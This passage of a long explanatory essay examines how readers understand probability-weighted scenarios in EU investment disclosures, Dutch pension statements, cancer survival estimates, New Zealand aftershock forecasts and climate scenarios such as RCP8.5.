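If u is the share of readers who understood the table, then for funds 0.229 = u + (1 − u) × 0.137, which makes u about 11%. The same calculation gives 4% for structured products and 13% for insurance products. The true share could be higher if confused readers copied the 90 from the table, since they would then be right less often than people who guessed. But even if every correct answer came from understanding, the share would be below a quarter, because more than three quarters of readers failed the reversed question.

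The 2015 study seemed much more encouraging at first. Two of its documents included the words "1 in 10 chance of getting less than this" next to the negative scenario. Participants then judged four statements true or false.

| Statement | Answered correctly |
|---|---|
| There is a 10% probability of an outcome worse than the negative scenario (true) | 67.5% |
| There is a 90% probability of an outcome worse than the negative scenario (false) | 73.7% |
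| There is a 9 in 10 chance of an outcome better than the negative scenario (true) | 53.2% |
| There is no chance of an outcome worse than the negative scenario (false) | 69.8% |

However, guessing at random between true and false would get about half of these answers right. If everyone who didn't know the answer had guessed, 67.5% correct would mean that 35% knew the answer to the direct statement, and 53.2% would mean that only about 6% knew the answer to the reversed one. That is in the same range as the 2020 estimates. The calculation is rough, since people who misunderstand a statement don't necessarily guess at random. Participants with high financial literacy did better. Among readers of a document for a product with several investment options, 60% of those with high financial literacy got the reversed statement right, compared with 48% of the others.

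Why did so few people manage the subtraction, when counting cases helped the gynaecologists in the mammogram study so much? One possible reason is that the counts in the 2020 table overlapped. The 50 investments that end up below the moderate amount include the 10 that end up below the unfavourable one, and the 90 below the favourable amount include both. The same information could be given as separate groups that add up to 100:

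- 10 investments end up below €8,900
- 40 end up between €8,900 and €11,700
- 40 end up between €11,700 and €15,300
- 10 end up above €15,300

A reader could then answer both of DevStat's questions by copying the answers from the document. Neither test included this format, but the European Commission's 2020 report recommends looking for other ways to present the likelihoods.

For structured products, adding the likelihoods made people more willing to answer but not much more accurate. The share who said the reversed question was unclear fell from 22.1% to 14.7%, while the share who got it wrong rose from 69.3% to 72.8%. Across all the comprehension questions about structured products, participants found the information clearer, but the improvement in their accuracy was not statistically significant. Accuracy did improve for funds and insurance products, by about 4 percentage points. The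 gap between people with a university-level education and those with only primary education was larger, at about 7 points for funds and 5 for insurance products.

These effects also can't be attributed to the likelihoods alone, because the new version had fewer dates and no stress scenario, which left readers with fewer numbers to search through. Testing another version for each type of product, the old table with a column of likelihoods added, would have separated the effects of the two changes.

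### Moderate, stress and worst case

When DevStat asked about the moderate scenario, only between 6% and 9% of participants correctly identified the most probable value of the investment at the end of the holding period. The version of the document made no significant difference.

The low scores are partly the fault of the question. The European Commission's report counts an answer as correct if the investment is equally likely to end up above or below it. That amount is the median, but the question asked for the most *probable* value, which can be different. For example, a product might guarantee the investor's money back. Out of 100 investments of €10,000, 30 might return exactly €10,000, while the other 70 are spread thinly between €10,000 and €15,000. The most probable value is then €10,000, but the median is higher. This question also had no "not clear" option. Few people chose the moderate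 amount as the most probable one, which is odd if readers generally treat the middle scenario as the forecast, but the wording is too confusing for this result to be strong evidence.

The 2015 study asked a simpler question about the middle, or neutral, scenario. When the document gave probabilities, 40% of those who saw a table and 37% of those who saw line graphs correctly said that the neutral scenario was the most likely. Between 20% and 24% still found the answer unclear.

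Readers also understood the stress scenario poorly. Only 26% of readers of the fund document and 29% of readers of the structured product document chose the correct description of it from several options. About a third said the answer was not clear. The 2020 report treats this as support for removing the scenario.

Some people also mistook ordinary good and bad outcomes for the limits of what could happen. In the second phase of the 2015 study, 46% of participants recognised that the positive scenario stood for advantageous market conditions, while 25% thought it stood for the best possible ones. Another 21% thought it stood for disadvantageous conditions, which suggests that some of them weren't reading closely. The document stated a 1 in 10 chance of getting less than the negative scenario, yet 30% of participants did not correctly reject the statement that nothing could be worse. An investor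 who makes this mistake with the invented fund above will think €8,900 is the least she can get back, and may invest money she cannot afford to lose.

Participants made a similar mistake in the section on risk. One of the 2015 documents separately rated the risk that the company behind the product would default, or be unable to pay. Participants then judged whether an investor could lose money in that way. Overall, 61% of this document's readers answered correctly, but only 51% did so when the product had a low risk of default. The European Commission's 2015 report suggests that some people took "low risk" to mean "no risk".

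Readers also put too much trust in exact figures. Only 26% of participants understood that an investor's actual costs might differ from those in the document, although the text explained this. About 35% believed the figures were exact, and the rest were unsure.

### Adding examples, graphs and past returns

DevStat tested whether illustrative scenarios help people understand structured products by adding them to the version of the disclosure that stated likelihoods. The scenarios made no significant difference to answers on either question about likelihood. The share of correct answers was 17.5% on the direct question and 14.1% on the reversed one, compared with 19.2% and 12.5% when readers saw only the likelihoods. Participants were no better at choosing the best product either. The European Commission's report concludes that readers didn't seem to process or use the scenarios.

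The examples in the KID did not visibly harm people's understanding of the likelihoods, unlike the stories that drew people away from statistics in other experiments. But the KID examples were dry calculations using a financial formula, with no victim and no emotion, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a vivid threat scenario.

About two thirds (66%) of the people who saw a graph of past performance agreed that nobody can accurately predict the likelihood of future returns, because the future can differ from the past. But when the questions became more specific, many people still used the past as a guide. For funds, 39% wrongly accepted that a run of positive years gave them an above-average chance of making money, and 37% wrongly accepted that the next return was more likely to match the one from 2018 than the one from 2013. Some people must have agreed with the general warning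 and also accepted one of these claims, since 66% plus either figure is more than 100%.

More complicated graphs also caused problems. For insurance products, DevStat tested one graph with two sets of past figures and another with three. The share of people who chose the better product was 4.5 percentage points lower with the three-set graph than with likelihoods alone.

The first phase of the 2015 study had already compared simple and complex ways of showing the scenarios. Two formats showed a range of outcomes by probability, one as a widening "funnel of doubt" and the other as a bar chart. Both did worse than tables on most questions, and the European authorities dropped them before the second phase. But the funnel was the best of the five formats on one question. Asked which of two products had more unpredictable returns, 32% of people who saw funnels answered correctly, compared with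 22% of those who saw tables with three dates and 20% of those who saw bar charts.

Participants' preferences were an unreliable guide to choosing a format. In the second phase, they liked the most detailed risk section best and the simplest one least, but the simplest one gave them the best understanding of the risks.

### Choosing well without understanding

Despite these mistakes, participants in the 2020 test mostly picked the better investment. DevStat gave them two products of the same type, one of which was objectively better, and asked where they would invest €10,000.

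| Product | Chose the better product, across all versions of the KID |
|---|---|
| Funds | 72–75% |
| Structured products | 68–71% |
| Insurance products | 71–75% |

For funds, the figure was 72.3% with the unweighted table and 75.1% with likelihoods, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding likelihoods made no significant difference for the other products either.

These percentages need the same correction as the true-or-false questions, because a person who picks one of two products at random is right half the time. If every participant who couldn't identify the better product guessed, only 36% to 50% of participants could identify it.

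Even these people may not have needed to understand the scenarios, because a reader can pick the table with the larger amounts without knowing how likely they are. The other answers fit this explanation. More than half of the participants could identify the fund with the higher expected return, but only 29% of those who saw the unweighted table and 25% of those who saw likelihoods could identify the fund with the less predictable return. In both groups, wrong answers to that question outnumbered right ones by about two to one or more.

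The new version helped people recognise guarantees. The share who could tell which fund guaranteed their money back rose from 24% to 32%, and the share who could tell which one guaranteed a profit rose from 24% to 31%. The likely reason is that the new minimum scenario shows the guaranteed amount, which people can't work out from a likelihood such as "10 times out of 100, you would get less".

When participants chose between products of different types, neither option was objectively better, so DevStat checked whether their choices matched their attitudes to risk. In comparisons that included an insurance product, seeing likelihoods seemed to steer people who were afraid of losses away from the product more likely to lose money. In comparisons of funds with structured products, however, the more risk-averse participants who saw likelihoods tended to choose the more volatile product.

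### The Italian test

A smaller study, *Financial disclosure, risk perception and investment choices* (Gentile, Linciano and colleagues, 2015), looked more directly at how risky people think a product is. It was published by Consob, Italy's financial markets regulator. In the test, 254 Italian investors read information sheets about four real products, two structured bonds and two shares, without knowing what type of product each sheet described or who had issued it.

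The sheets presented risk in four ways. One sheet condensed it into a single indicator, and another listed separate measures, such as volatility and the issuer's probability of default. A what-if sheet showed what the investor would get under assumed conditions, and a probabilistic sheet gave the probabilities of different results, based on a model of expected returns.

The investors found both types of scenario sheet more complex and less useful than the other two. They then ranked four sheets from least to most risky. They made the most correct rankings with the sheets that had separate measures, and more mistakes with both types of scenario sheet. They more often overestimated the risk with the what-if sheet and underestimated it with the probabilistic sheet.

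The what-if sheet described a bond that was already on the market, while the probabilistic sheet described a different, newly issued one. Differences between the bonds could therefore have caused the difference in how people ranked the sheets, so the result doesn't establish that unweighted scenarios frighten people or that probabilities reassure them. The two ranking errors may also have been partly the same error, because placing one sheet too high forces at least one other too low.

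One comparison avoids the first problem. The sheet with separate measures and the what-if sheet described the same existing bond, and people ranked it correctly more often with the separate measures. This is reasonable evidence that the what-if scenarios distorted people's view of the risk. We can't tell from this comparison how people would have ranked the bond if its scenarios had come with probabilities.

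Gentile and colleagues also found that when a sheet seemed complex, people were less willing to invest and tended to see more risk in the product. Complexity would therefore deter people from good products as well as bad ones. Financial knowledge made people less hesitant to judge the risk, but people who were less hesitant usually got the ranking wrong, which the researchers suspect was due to overconfidence.

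### Faulty figures and faulty formats

By 2018, firms and national governments were complaining about the scenarios in the new KIDs. According to the European Commission's 2020 report, they feared the scenarios would give investors the wrong expectations, because recent economic conditions had made the amounts look too good if readers took them as best estimates. The complaint combines a possible fault in the calculation, which might make the amounts too high, with a possible fault in the format, or at least in how people read it, which might lead them to take the amounts as forecasts.

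The two faults need different evidence. To find out whether the amounts are right, a regulator has to compare them with what investors later received, because surveying readers cannot reveal an error in the amounts. If 10 investments out of 100 are supposed to end up below the unfavourable scenario and 30 do, the calculation is wrong, however well people understand the table.

A test of product choice cannot show whether a disclosure gives readers realistic expectations. Suppose two funds can realistically be expected to grow from €10,000 to €11,500 and €11,000, but a method based on unusually good years adds €3,000 to both. The KIDs then show €14,500 and €14,000. A reader will still choose the better fund, and DevStat would count her choice as correct, but she now expects a profit of €4,500 instead of €1,500. As a result, she may save too little for retirement or take money out of a safe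 account that she would otherwise have left alone.

The European Supervisory Authorities (2020), the three EU bodies that oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, nevertheless relied heavily on participants' product choices when deciding what to do. Since participants had chosen well whichever version they saw, the authorities concluded that the presentation might not need substantial change, "provided that appropriate figures are shown", and kept the scenarios. The condition was sound, since the calculation needed separate attention. The conclusion about the presentation is harder to defend, because the same participants had mostly misunderstood it. A good ranking of two products is enough for someone who has already decided to buy one of them, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to invest at all.

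The EU's amended rules of 2021 kept performance scenarios, revised the calculation that had produced faulty figures, and added warnings against reading the scenarios as forecasts. How well the warnings work is uncertain. The 2020 test didn't isolate their effect, since no two of its 10 versions differed only in the warning. The results for past performance give some reason for doubt, because people can agree that the future is unpredictable and still rely on last year's return. A warning that a scenario isn't a forecast also doesn't tell readers how likely the scenario is, and most readers of the unweighted table were willing to judge that for themselves.

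The United Kingdom, which had inherited the KID from EU law, instead replaced the performance scenarios in 2022 with a narrative description of how the product might perform, and its new rules for 2026 also use a narrative. This deals with both faults, because readers no longer see projected amounts that could be wrong or that they could mistake for a forecast.

The drawback of the UK approach is that an investor who reads only that a fund "could fall sharply if share prices drop" has to imagine the size of the loss as well as its likelihood. The EU tests can't show whether she would do better or worse than someone with a table, because every full KID in them contained projected amounts. If most people supply a likelihood when a table leaves it out, they will probably also supply an amount when the text leaves that out. The UK approach would then replace errors in firms' calculations with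 errors that differ from reader to reader, which are much harder for a regulator to find or correct.

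## Scenarios with a stated probability in pensions, medicine and earthquake forecasts

A weighted scenario describes a course of events readers can picture and states how likely it is. Dutch pension funds, Australian cancer specialists and New Zealand's earthquake scientists all use forms of it with the public. We can't easily tell how well readers understand these scenarios, because hardly anyone has tested the same scenario with and without its probability on separate groups. The closest test is still that of the EU investment document with likelihoods, and most readers misread that version. Among the studies of pensions, survival times and aftershocks described below, only a Dutch experiment gave different groups different versions, and none of those versions included a probability.

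### Three amounts on a Dutch pension statement

Dutch pension funds used to show employees a single projection of their pension. Since September 2019 they have had to show three, in a graphic modelled on a car's navigation system. *Pension Risk Communication in the Netherlands* (Prast, 2020) translates an example from the Dutch financial markets regulator. The arrow pointing straight ahead leads to an "expected final result" of €1,920 a month. The arrow on the left leads to €1,590 "in case of misfortune", and the one on the right to €1,980 "with a little luck".

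The three amounts come from 2,000 simulated futures for the economy, each of which produces a pension. A regulation in the Staatscourant (2018), the Dutch government gazette, defines the low amount as the 5th percentile of these pensions, the expected amount as the 50th and the high amount as the 95th. This means that 5% of the simulated pensions are below the low amount, half are below the expected amount and 5% are above the high amount.

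The compulsory wording includes none of these percentages. Funds may add information, so savers learn the likelihoods only if someone has written an explanation and they read it. *What happens in good times or in bad times?*, a web page from the pension fund PME, gives a 50% chance of a pension below the expected amount and a 5% chance of one beyond each outer amount. A question-and-answer sheet from VCP, a trade union federation, tells readers that "in practice" their pension will end up between the outer amounts, and only then gives the 5% chance at each end, which together make a 10% chance that it will fall outside them.

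### What the 5% belongs to

The example below turns such a distribution into three weighted scenarios. It assumes that the regulator's sample amounts are the percentiles for one saver. It splits her 2,000 simulated pensions into the lowest 100, the highest 100 and the 1,800 in between, and uses the median of each group as its typical case. The typical amounts for the two outer groups are invented.

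| Scenario | Pensions in the group | Number of futures | Probability | Typical amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad times | Below €1,590 | 100 | 5% | €1,520 |
| Ordinary times | €1,590 to €1,980 | 1,800 | 90% | €1,920 |
| Good times | Above €1,980 | 100 | 5% | €2,010 |

Each probability applies to a whole group of futures, and the three add up to 100%. The official graphic shows the boundaries between the groups, not a typical case from each. A common mistake is to attach the 5% to the boundary and read it as a 5% chance of receiving €1,590. If one of the 2,000 futures rounds to €1,590, the chance of that exact amount is 0.05%. A reader of PME's page who makes the same mistake takes 5%, 50% and 5% as the chances of the three amounts, which leaves 40% of the futures unaccounted for.

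A saver who budgets for €1,590 as her bad outcome will be short of money in every future in the bad group, typically by €70 a month.

The phrase "in case of misfortune" is also misleading because it makes the low amount look like a prediction of what she will get if the economy does badly. Even if "misfortune" covers the entire lower half of possible futures, only one in ten of those ends below €1,590, since 5% of all futures do and 5% is a tenth of 50%.

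Readers can also easily miss the information in the distances between the amounts. In the example, 45% of the futures lie in the €330 below the expected amount and another 45% in the €60 above it. A €10 band therefore holds, on average, about 1.4% of the futures in the lower range and 7.5% in the upper range. The "expected" amount is the median, and the average pension is almost certainly lower.

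### How savers read the arrows

*Begrip en interpretatie navigatiemetafoor en pensioenscenario's* (Bakker and Dankfort, 2022) reports interviews that the Dutch social affairs ministry commissioned to find out how people understood the graphic. The participants were workers and pensioners, who looked at their own pension amounts during the interviews. Without a comparison group, the interviews can reveal misreadings but not whether another format would prevent them. Nearly all the participants thought they were seeing the graphic for the first time, although it had been in use for about three years.

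Participants took the middle amount to be the most likely because its arrow was the largest and darkest, pointed straight ahead and was labelled "expected". This fits the idea that readers treat a middle scenario as the forecast, though here the designers had encouraged them to. But participants expected their own pensions to fall between the low and middle amounts, and some planned on the lowest. They mentioned inflation, the war in Ukraine and not wanting to count on money they might not get. A note giving a 50% chance of receiving more than the middle amount and a 50% chance of receiving less would have to overcome that pessimism.

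Some participants, mostly people with less education or weak reading skills, thought the three amounts were the only possible outcomes. "It's either amount x or amount y," one 34-year-old said. Others understood that the amounts described a range but often thought the lowest and highest were the limits of that range. The sentence "5% of futures are lower than this" would contradict both misreadings, but the interviews didn't test it.

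Confusion about what the amounts measure may matter more than confusion about how likely they are. The amounts already allow for future inflation, but most participants didn't realise this, and some deducted it again. With 20 years until retirement and inflation of 2% a year, a second deduction reduces €1,920 to about €1,290, well below the bad-case amount. The graphic also shows the pension "built up" so far. Prast asked people at two pension conference sessions what that amount referred to, and none of them answered correctly. A draft decree on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation site, later proposed removing the amount beneath the graphic from the national pension website.

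Van Weelden, Jongenelen and colleagues ran the only experiment with comparison groups, in *Visuele communicatie van onzekere pensioenuitkeringen* (2022). They assigned each of 186 people one of three graphics: the three arrows, a fan of eleven lines, or a band of colour that faded towards the edges. All three had the same labels and no probabilities. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how likely a pension of around each of seven amounts was.

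With every graphic, people judged an amount less likely the further it was from the expected amount. The arrows raised the judged likelihood of the bad-case amount by 0.86 points compared with the fan and by 0.59 points compared with the colour band. Van Weelden and colleagues call these differences limited and suggest that participants may have linked the familiar arrows with gloomy pension news.

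Their standard for a good answer is open to question, though. They wanted the ratings to fall equally on both sides of the expected amount, but the bad-case amount was 25% below it and the good-case amount only 12.5% above. If these were the 5th and 95th percentiles, pensions would be clustered twice as densely above the expected amount as below it, and a reader who understood this would give unequal ratings.

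Graphics that show the probabilities themselves may help more. In interviews for *In conversation about visualizations of expected pension amount* (2025), savers interpreted the arrows and the fan almost identically. They found a plot that used dots to show the probabilities of different outcomes complex but insightful, and the paper suggests combining it with the arrows.

Another method is to let people experience the likelihoods. In *Visualization Preferences in the Risk Preference Assessment* (2026), researchers interviewed 13 pension savers who, in one part of the exercise, saw twenty semi-randomly chosen outcomes one at a time. If the twenty draws were purely random, about 36% of people would see none of the worst 5% of outcomes (0.95²⁰) and might conclude that such outcomes don't occur.

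Even a saver who understands the percentages may have little use for them. Prast imagines an ideal reader who wants protection against a pension below €1,920. This reader can't choose how her fund invests, and if she saves more, she will probably end up with too much. She needs a product that pays out only if her pension is disappointing, and Prast found none on the market. Many of Bakker and Dankfort's interviewees also felt they could do little about the outcome, and some put the information aside for that reason.

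### Survival times for people with advanced cancer

When a patient with advanced cancer asks how long she has to live, her doctor may give the median survival time, by which half of similar patients have died. If that is 12 months, the patient may conclude that she has a year to live. The Australian oncologist Belinda Kiely and her colleagues recommend giving worst-case, typical and best-case survival times instead. They multiply the median by fixed numbers to get these times, and give the rough proportion of patients each applies to.

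| Scenario | Multiple of the median | Survival if the median is 12 months | Proportion of patients | Proportion if the risk of death never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Up to ¼ | Less than 3 months | About 10% | 16% |
| Typical | ½ to 2 | 6 to 24 months | About 50% | 46% |
| Best case | 3 or more | 36 months or longer | About 10% | 12.5% |

The last column is a check on the rule, using the simplest possible survival curve. If patients face the same risk of death every month, the share still alive after t months is

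S(t) = 0.5^(t/m)

where m is the median. After three times the median, 0.5³ or 12.5% are alive, which is close to the rule's 10%. The match is worse for early deaths. Patients usually have to be fairly well to begin the treatments for which doctors know the median, which may be why fewer die early than the formula implies. The same curve shows how little the median alone tells a patient, since only about 3% of patients would die within two weeks or so of the 12-month mark.

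These scenarios avoid the percentile mistake, because "36 months or longer" describes the whole group that the 10% refers to. But none of them describes the roughly 30% of patients who live for 3 to 6 months or for 24 to 36 months, so a patient who adds up 10%, 50% and 10% may reasonably ask what happens to everyone else.

In *Using scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, Kiely, McCaughan and colleagues (2012) surveyed 505 people with experience of cancer about this approach. The respondents came from oncology clinics and a breast cancer network. They considered two ways of explaining life expectancy to a hypothetical patient, one with the three scenarios and one with the median alone.

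| The explanation would... | Agreed, three scenarios | Agreed, median alone |
|---|---|---|
| Make sense | 93% | 75% |
| Be helpful | 93% | 69% |
| Convey hope | 68% | 44% |

The same people judged both formats, so the survey is good evidence that these respondents preferred the scenarios. Of the respondents, 74% were women and 64% had had breast cancer, so other patients might feel differently.

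People can agree that an explanation "would make sense" without understanding it. A test of understanding would ask people shown different formats how many of 100 similar patients live longer than three years, and compare their answers. The preference ratings can't replace such a test, since preferences were a poor guide to understanding in the EU's investment tests.

The result for hope is hard to interpret for the same reason. Patients could agree that the scenarios convey hope whether they understood the probabilities or forgot them. A patient with a median survival of 12 months has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of living three years. If she had taken the median as a deadline, she would be right to feel more hopeful on learning this. Another patient might remember the three years and forget the 1 in 10, much as people in other studies overestimated the chance of an outcome described as "possible".

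### Aftershock scenarios after Kaikōura

Large earthquakes set off aftershocks that usually become less frequent over time, though a few can be very destructive. After a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Kaikōura, New Zealand, on 14 November 2016, the research institute GNS Science published forecasts on its GeoNet website. *Earthquake forecasts and their applications following the M7.8 2016 Kaikoura earthquake* (Rhoades, Gerstenberger and colleagues, 2017) describes three types of forecast: tables of the expected number of earthquakes, maps of the probability of strong shaking, and scenarios with probabilities.

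The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, reproduced the scenarios that November. In Scenario 1, aftershocks would continue to become less frequent, with a probability of more than 99% over the next 30 days. Two less likely scenarios could occur "alongside Scenario 1", so the three were not alternatives. A reader who missed the word "alongside" would have concluded that everything else had a probability of less than 1%. Yet the article's headline gave a 25% chance of an aftershock of magnitude 7 or more in that period.

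Calling Scenario 1 the "most likely" was correct but not very informative, because aftershocks can become less frequent overall even in a month that includes a disaster. People deciding whether to sleep in a damaged house need to know how strong the worst aftershock might be.

Sorting outcomes by the largest earthquake would give them scenarios that exclude one another. GeoNet's *Earthquake forecasts* gave these probabilities in February 2025 for at least one earthquake of each size in the Kaikōura area within a year: 88% for magnitude 5.0–5.9, 29% for 6.0–6.9 and 3% for 7 or more. These add up to more than 100%, because a year can bring earthquakes of several sizes. If the three are treated as independent, the results are:

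| Largest earthquake of the year | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7 or more | 0.03 | 3% |
| Magnitude 6.0–6.9 | 0.97 × 0.29 | 28% |
| Magnitude 5.0–5.9 | 0.97 × 0.71 × 0.88 | 61% |
| Below magnitude 5 | 0.97 × 0.71 × 0.12 | 8% |

A seismologist's figures would differ somewhat, because large earthquakes trigger smaller ones. But each row could now have its own story, and the probabilities would still add up.

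Readers in 2016 also had to notice which area each forecast covered. GeoNet's one-year scenarios covered a larger area than the probability table on the same page, so the percentages differed slightly. GeoNet explained this and the new data behind the scenarios, but a hurried reader could easily have mistaken the difference for an error.

Most of the evidence on how people used the forecasts comes from officials. According to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, Julia Becker of GNS Science and her colleagues surveyed the institute's own staff and people at other agencies, including emergency managers, planners and responders, about a month after the earthquake. *Forecasting for a Fractured Land* (Becker, Potter and colleagues, 2020) reports that agencies used the forecasts for practical decisions, such as whether people could safely enter buildings, but still found it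 difficult to apply probabilities to such decisions. The survey had no comparison group. It covered all forms of the forecasts, so it can't show whether the scenarios helped more than the tables or maps did.

Some decisions depend more on rates than on stories. Temblor's *How do people use aftershock forecasts?* reports that the researcher Anne Wein saw forecasts used for building standards and land-use policy after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. An engineer setting a standard for thousands of buildings needs to know how often strong shaking will occur over decades, and a story about one aftershock would add little.

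Hours after the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake, GNS Science gave a 12% probability of another of similar size within the same day. The NZ Herald reports that just hearing such figures can make some people anxious. Their anxiety doesn't mean they misunderstood the figures, since a 12% chance of a second earthquake that large is a good reason to worry.

*Long-term Communication of Aftershock Forecasts* summarises a 2013 study on the earlier earthquakes around Christchurch, which found that different decision-makers needed different mixes of text, tables and graphics. People also needed simple messages with local context, advice on how to prepare, and more technical detail if they looked for it. Advice makes an exact reading of the probability less important for some decisions. A resident who misreads the 12% as 30% is just as safe once she fixes her bookcase to the wall, but an engineer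 who made the same mistake could impose needless costs on a whole city.

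## The case for and against giving scenarios probabilities

Seismologists can put percentages on aftershock scenarios because they have records of many earlier earthquakes. Climate researchers have no comparable set of past cases for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, and they have argued since at least 2001 about whether to give their emissions scenarios probabilities.

The argument concerned the 40 scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000 as "equally valid". Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that to combat global warming we must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should instead study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic was the first author of the IPCC's scenario report.

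The case for probabilities, which the IPCC summarised in 2007, has three premises:

1. People who have to act on a set of scenarios need to know roughly how likely each one is.
2. If the author doesn't tell them, they will supply likelihoods of their own.
3. The author can judge the likelihoods better than most of them can, partly because experts have techniques for controlling known biases.
4. So the author should state the likelihoods.

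Opponents dispute the first and third premises. They also object that some futures depend on choices the scenarios are meant to inform, and that stating probabilities draws attention to the scenario rated most likely and away from the others.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, call the standard way of using probabilities "predict-then-act". An analyst estimates how likely each possible future is, then ranks the options by how well they do on average. Lempert and colleagues accept that this often works very well but argue that it fails under deep uncertainty, when people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its inputs are or how to value the results.

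In their alternative, analysts start with the options, simulate each one in many futures, and look for a robust option, which does well compared with the others across a wide range of those futures.

Suppose the payments company's analysts can't agree on the chance of a €10 million outage next year and put it anywhere between 1% and 8%. The manager can buy full insurance for €300,000, or a €20,000 maintenance contract that would halve the chance of an outage. The table shows how each option compares, on average, with doing nothing.

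| Chance of the outage | Full insurance | Maintenance contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Loses €200,000 | Gains €30,000 |
| 3% | Breaks even | Gains €130,000 |
| 8% | Gains €500,000 | Gains €380,000 |

The maintenance contract pays off at every probability in the range, so the manager can sign it before her analysts agree on one. Insurance is the better choice only if the chance is above 5.6%. Lempert and colleagues present a climate study's results in much the same way, by showing how probable someone would have to think severe damage and high climate variability are before abandoning the robust strategy.

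But even a robust choice depends on some judgement of likelihood. If the chance of an outage is below 0.4%, the maintenance contract costs more than it saves. A weaker form of the first premise is therefore true. The manager needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.4%, but she may not need a more exact figure.

Before anyone makes a forecast, a decision-maker can work out the threshold at which it would change her choice. Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, recommends working backwards from the decision and asking whether it would change if the prediction changed. If it wouldn't, nobody needs the prediction. If it would, but nobody can make a precise enough prediction, Morgan suggests looking for options that are robust or can be taken in stages.

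### Likelihoods that users supply

Readers in the EU's investment tests supplied missing likelihoods when a questionnaire asked for them, but climate researchers did so without being asked. According to a report by Parson, Burkett and colleagues for the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, many users of the IPCC's scenarios assumed the probabilities they needed. Some counted scenarios, and others treated every value in the range as equally likely. These users were carrying out further assessments, so their behaviour is stronger evidence for the second premise than survey answers are.

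Critics of detailed storylines argue that a rich story seems more probable and also makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine, so a few such stories can make people more confident about the future. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments offer only indirect support for this because they used single sentences.

People can also repeat a scenario without its warnings. In 2002, a planning office in the US Department of Defense asked a consultancy, the Global Business Network, for a scenario of abrupt climate change. In the scenario, as the U.S. Climate Change Science Program describes it, Europe cools by 6 °F by 2020, and shortages of food, water and energy create 400 million migrants. The consultants acknowledged that this pushed the boundaries of what was plausible. In 2004, the London *Observer* used the scenario to criticise the US refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty,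 and other newspapers suggested that the government had suppressed it. The defence office had to explain that the report was a consultant's speculation.

Stating a probability might not have prevented this. A newspaper can leave out a number as easily as a warning, and readers of the simulated attack forecasts relied mostly on the narrative even when they had a number. So the second premise is a reason for authors to state a probability, but readers may not use it.

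### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The best-known dispute over a scenario with no stated probability concerns RCP8.5, one of the pathways that climate modellers adopted after the scenarios of 2000. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) says its developers meant it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientists and popular writers widely described it as "business as usual". Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, points out that this name suggests the scenario is likely if society makes no concerted effort to cut emissions. A sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts had used RCP8.5, even though several researchers had criticised its assumptions, including a dramatic expansion of coal.

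Modellers had a technical reason to choose RCP8.5. Larger emissions usually cause larger changes in the climate, which are easier to detect. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) notes that many large sets of simulations cover only the highest scenario. It adds that the commonly used scenarios were not chosen for their likelihood, and places the highest one at the fringe of likely outcomes. A reader who met RCP8.5 in study after study could easily have taken its frequent use as a sign that it was likely.

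The phrase "business as usual" also runs two likelihoods together:

P(emissions as high as RCP8.5) = P(no new climate policy) × P(emissions that high | no new climate policy)

Assuming that emissions can reach the level in a high-emissions scenario only without new policies, the probability of reaching it is the chance of no new policies multiplied by the chance that emissions get that high without them. If those chances were, say, 50% and 10%, the result would be 5%. A reader who takes "business as usual" to mean "what will happen unless we act" treats the second chance as 100%, and one who also expects no action treats both as 100%.

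Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, argued that people should stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, because more realistic baselines lead to better policy. Their paper drew three kinds of reply.

One objection concerned politics. Mann (2020) pointed out in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* that a *Wall Street Journal* article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. Hausfather had argued that business as usual would probably lead to about 3 °C of warming, rather than the usually cited 3 to 5 °C. The article's use of his piece suggests that some readers will take "the worst case is unlikely" to mean "the problem is small", although 3 °C of warming would still be very harmful. It is not evidence that RCP8.5 is likely.

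Another reply was that the dispute was mostly about a label. Gavin (2020), in the RealClimate blog post *BAU wow wow*, did not object to dropping the term "business as usual" but did not consider the change very substantive. That is fair for a modeller who knows what went into RCP8.5, but the label was the only information about likelihood that other readers got with the scenario.

Other defenders compared RCP8.5 with energy projections up to 2050 and found that, under existing policies, total emissions by then would be closer to RCP8.5 than to RCP4.5, a much lower pathway. Critics answered that intermediate scenarios from a newer set matched near-term emissions much better. Even a good match up to 2050 would be weak evidence about emissions in 2100, because an energy system can change a great deal in 50 years.

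In 2021, about twenty years after publishing scenarios without probabilities, the IPCC gave a verbal probability for RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5. It wrote that their likelihood "is considered low in light of recent developments in the energy sector", a passage quoted in *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024). Readers who thought either was the most likely scenario could learn from this that it wasn't, but "low" could mean 2% or 20%.

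The newest pathways come from the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which modelling groups around the world run the same scenarios. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) lists seven: high, high-low, medium, medium-low, low, very low and low-negative. The name "high" describes the emissions and doesn't suggest that the world is heading there. *GCMagicc v1* adds separate projections for current policies and for countries' pledges, so people no longer have to use the high pathway to see where current policies lead. The paper describes these added projections as the most relevant for near-term policy and impact studies.

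These names may create a different problem, because the new set has an odd number of scenarios and one of its pathways is called "medium". The U.S. Climate Change Science Program reports that many scenario developers prefer an even number, so that users can't pick the middle scenario and treat it as a confident forecast.

### Finding a basis for a number

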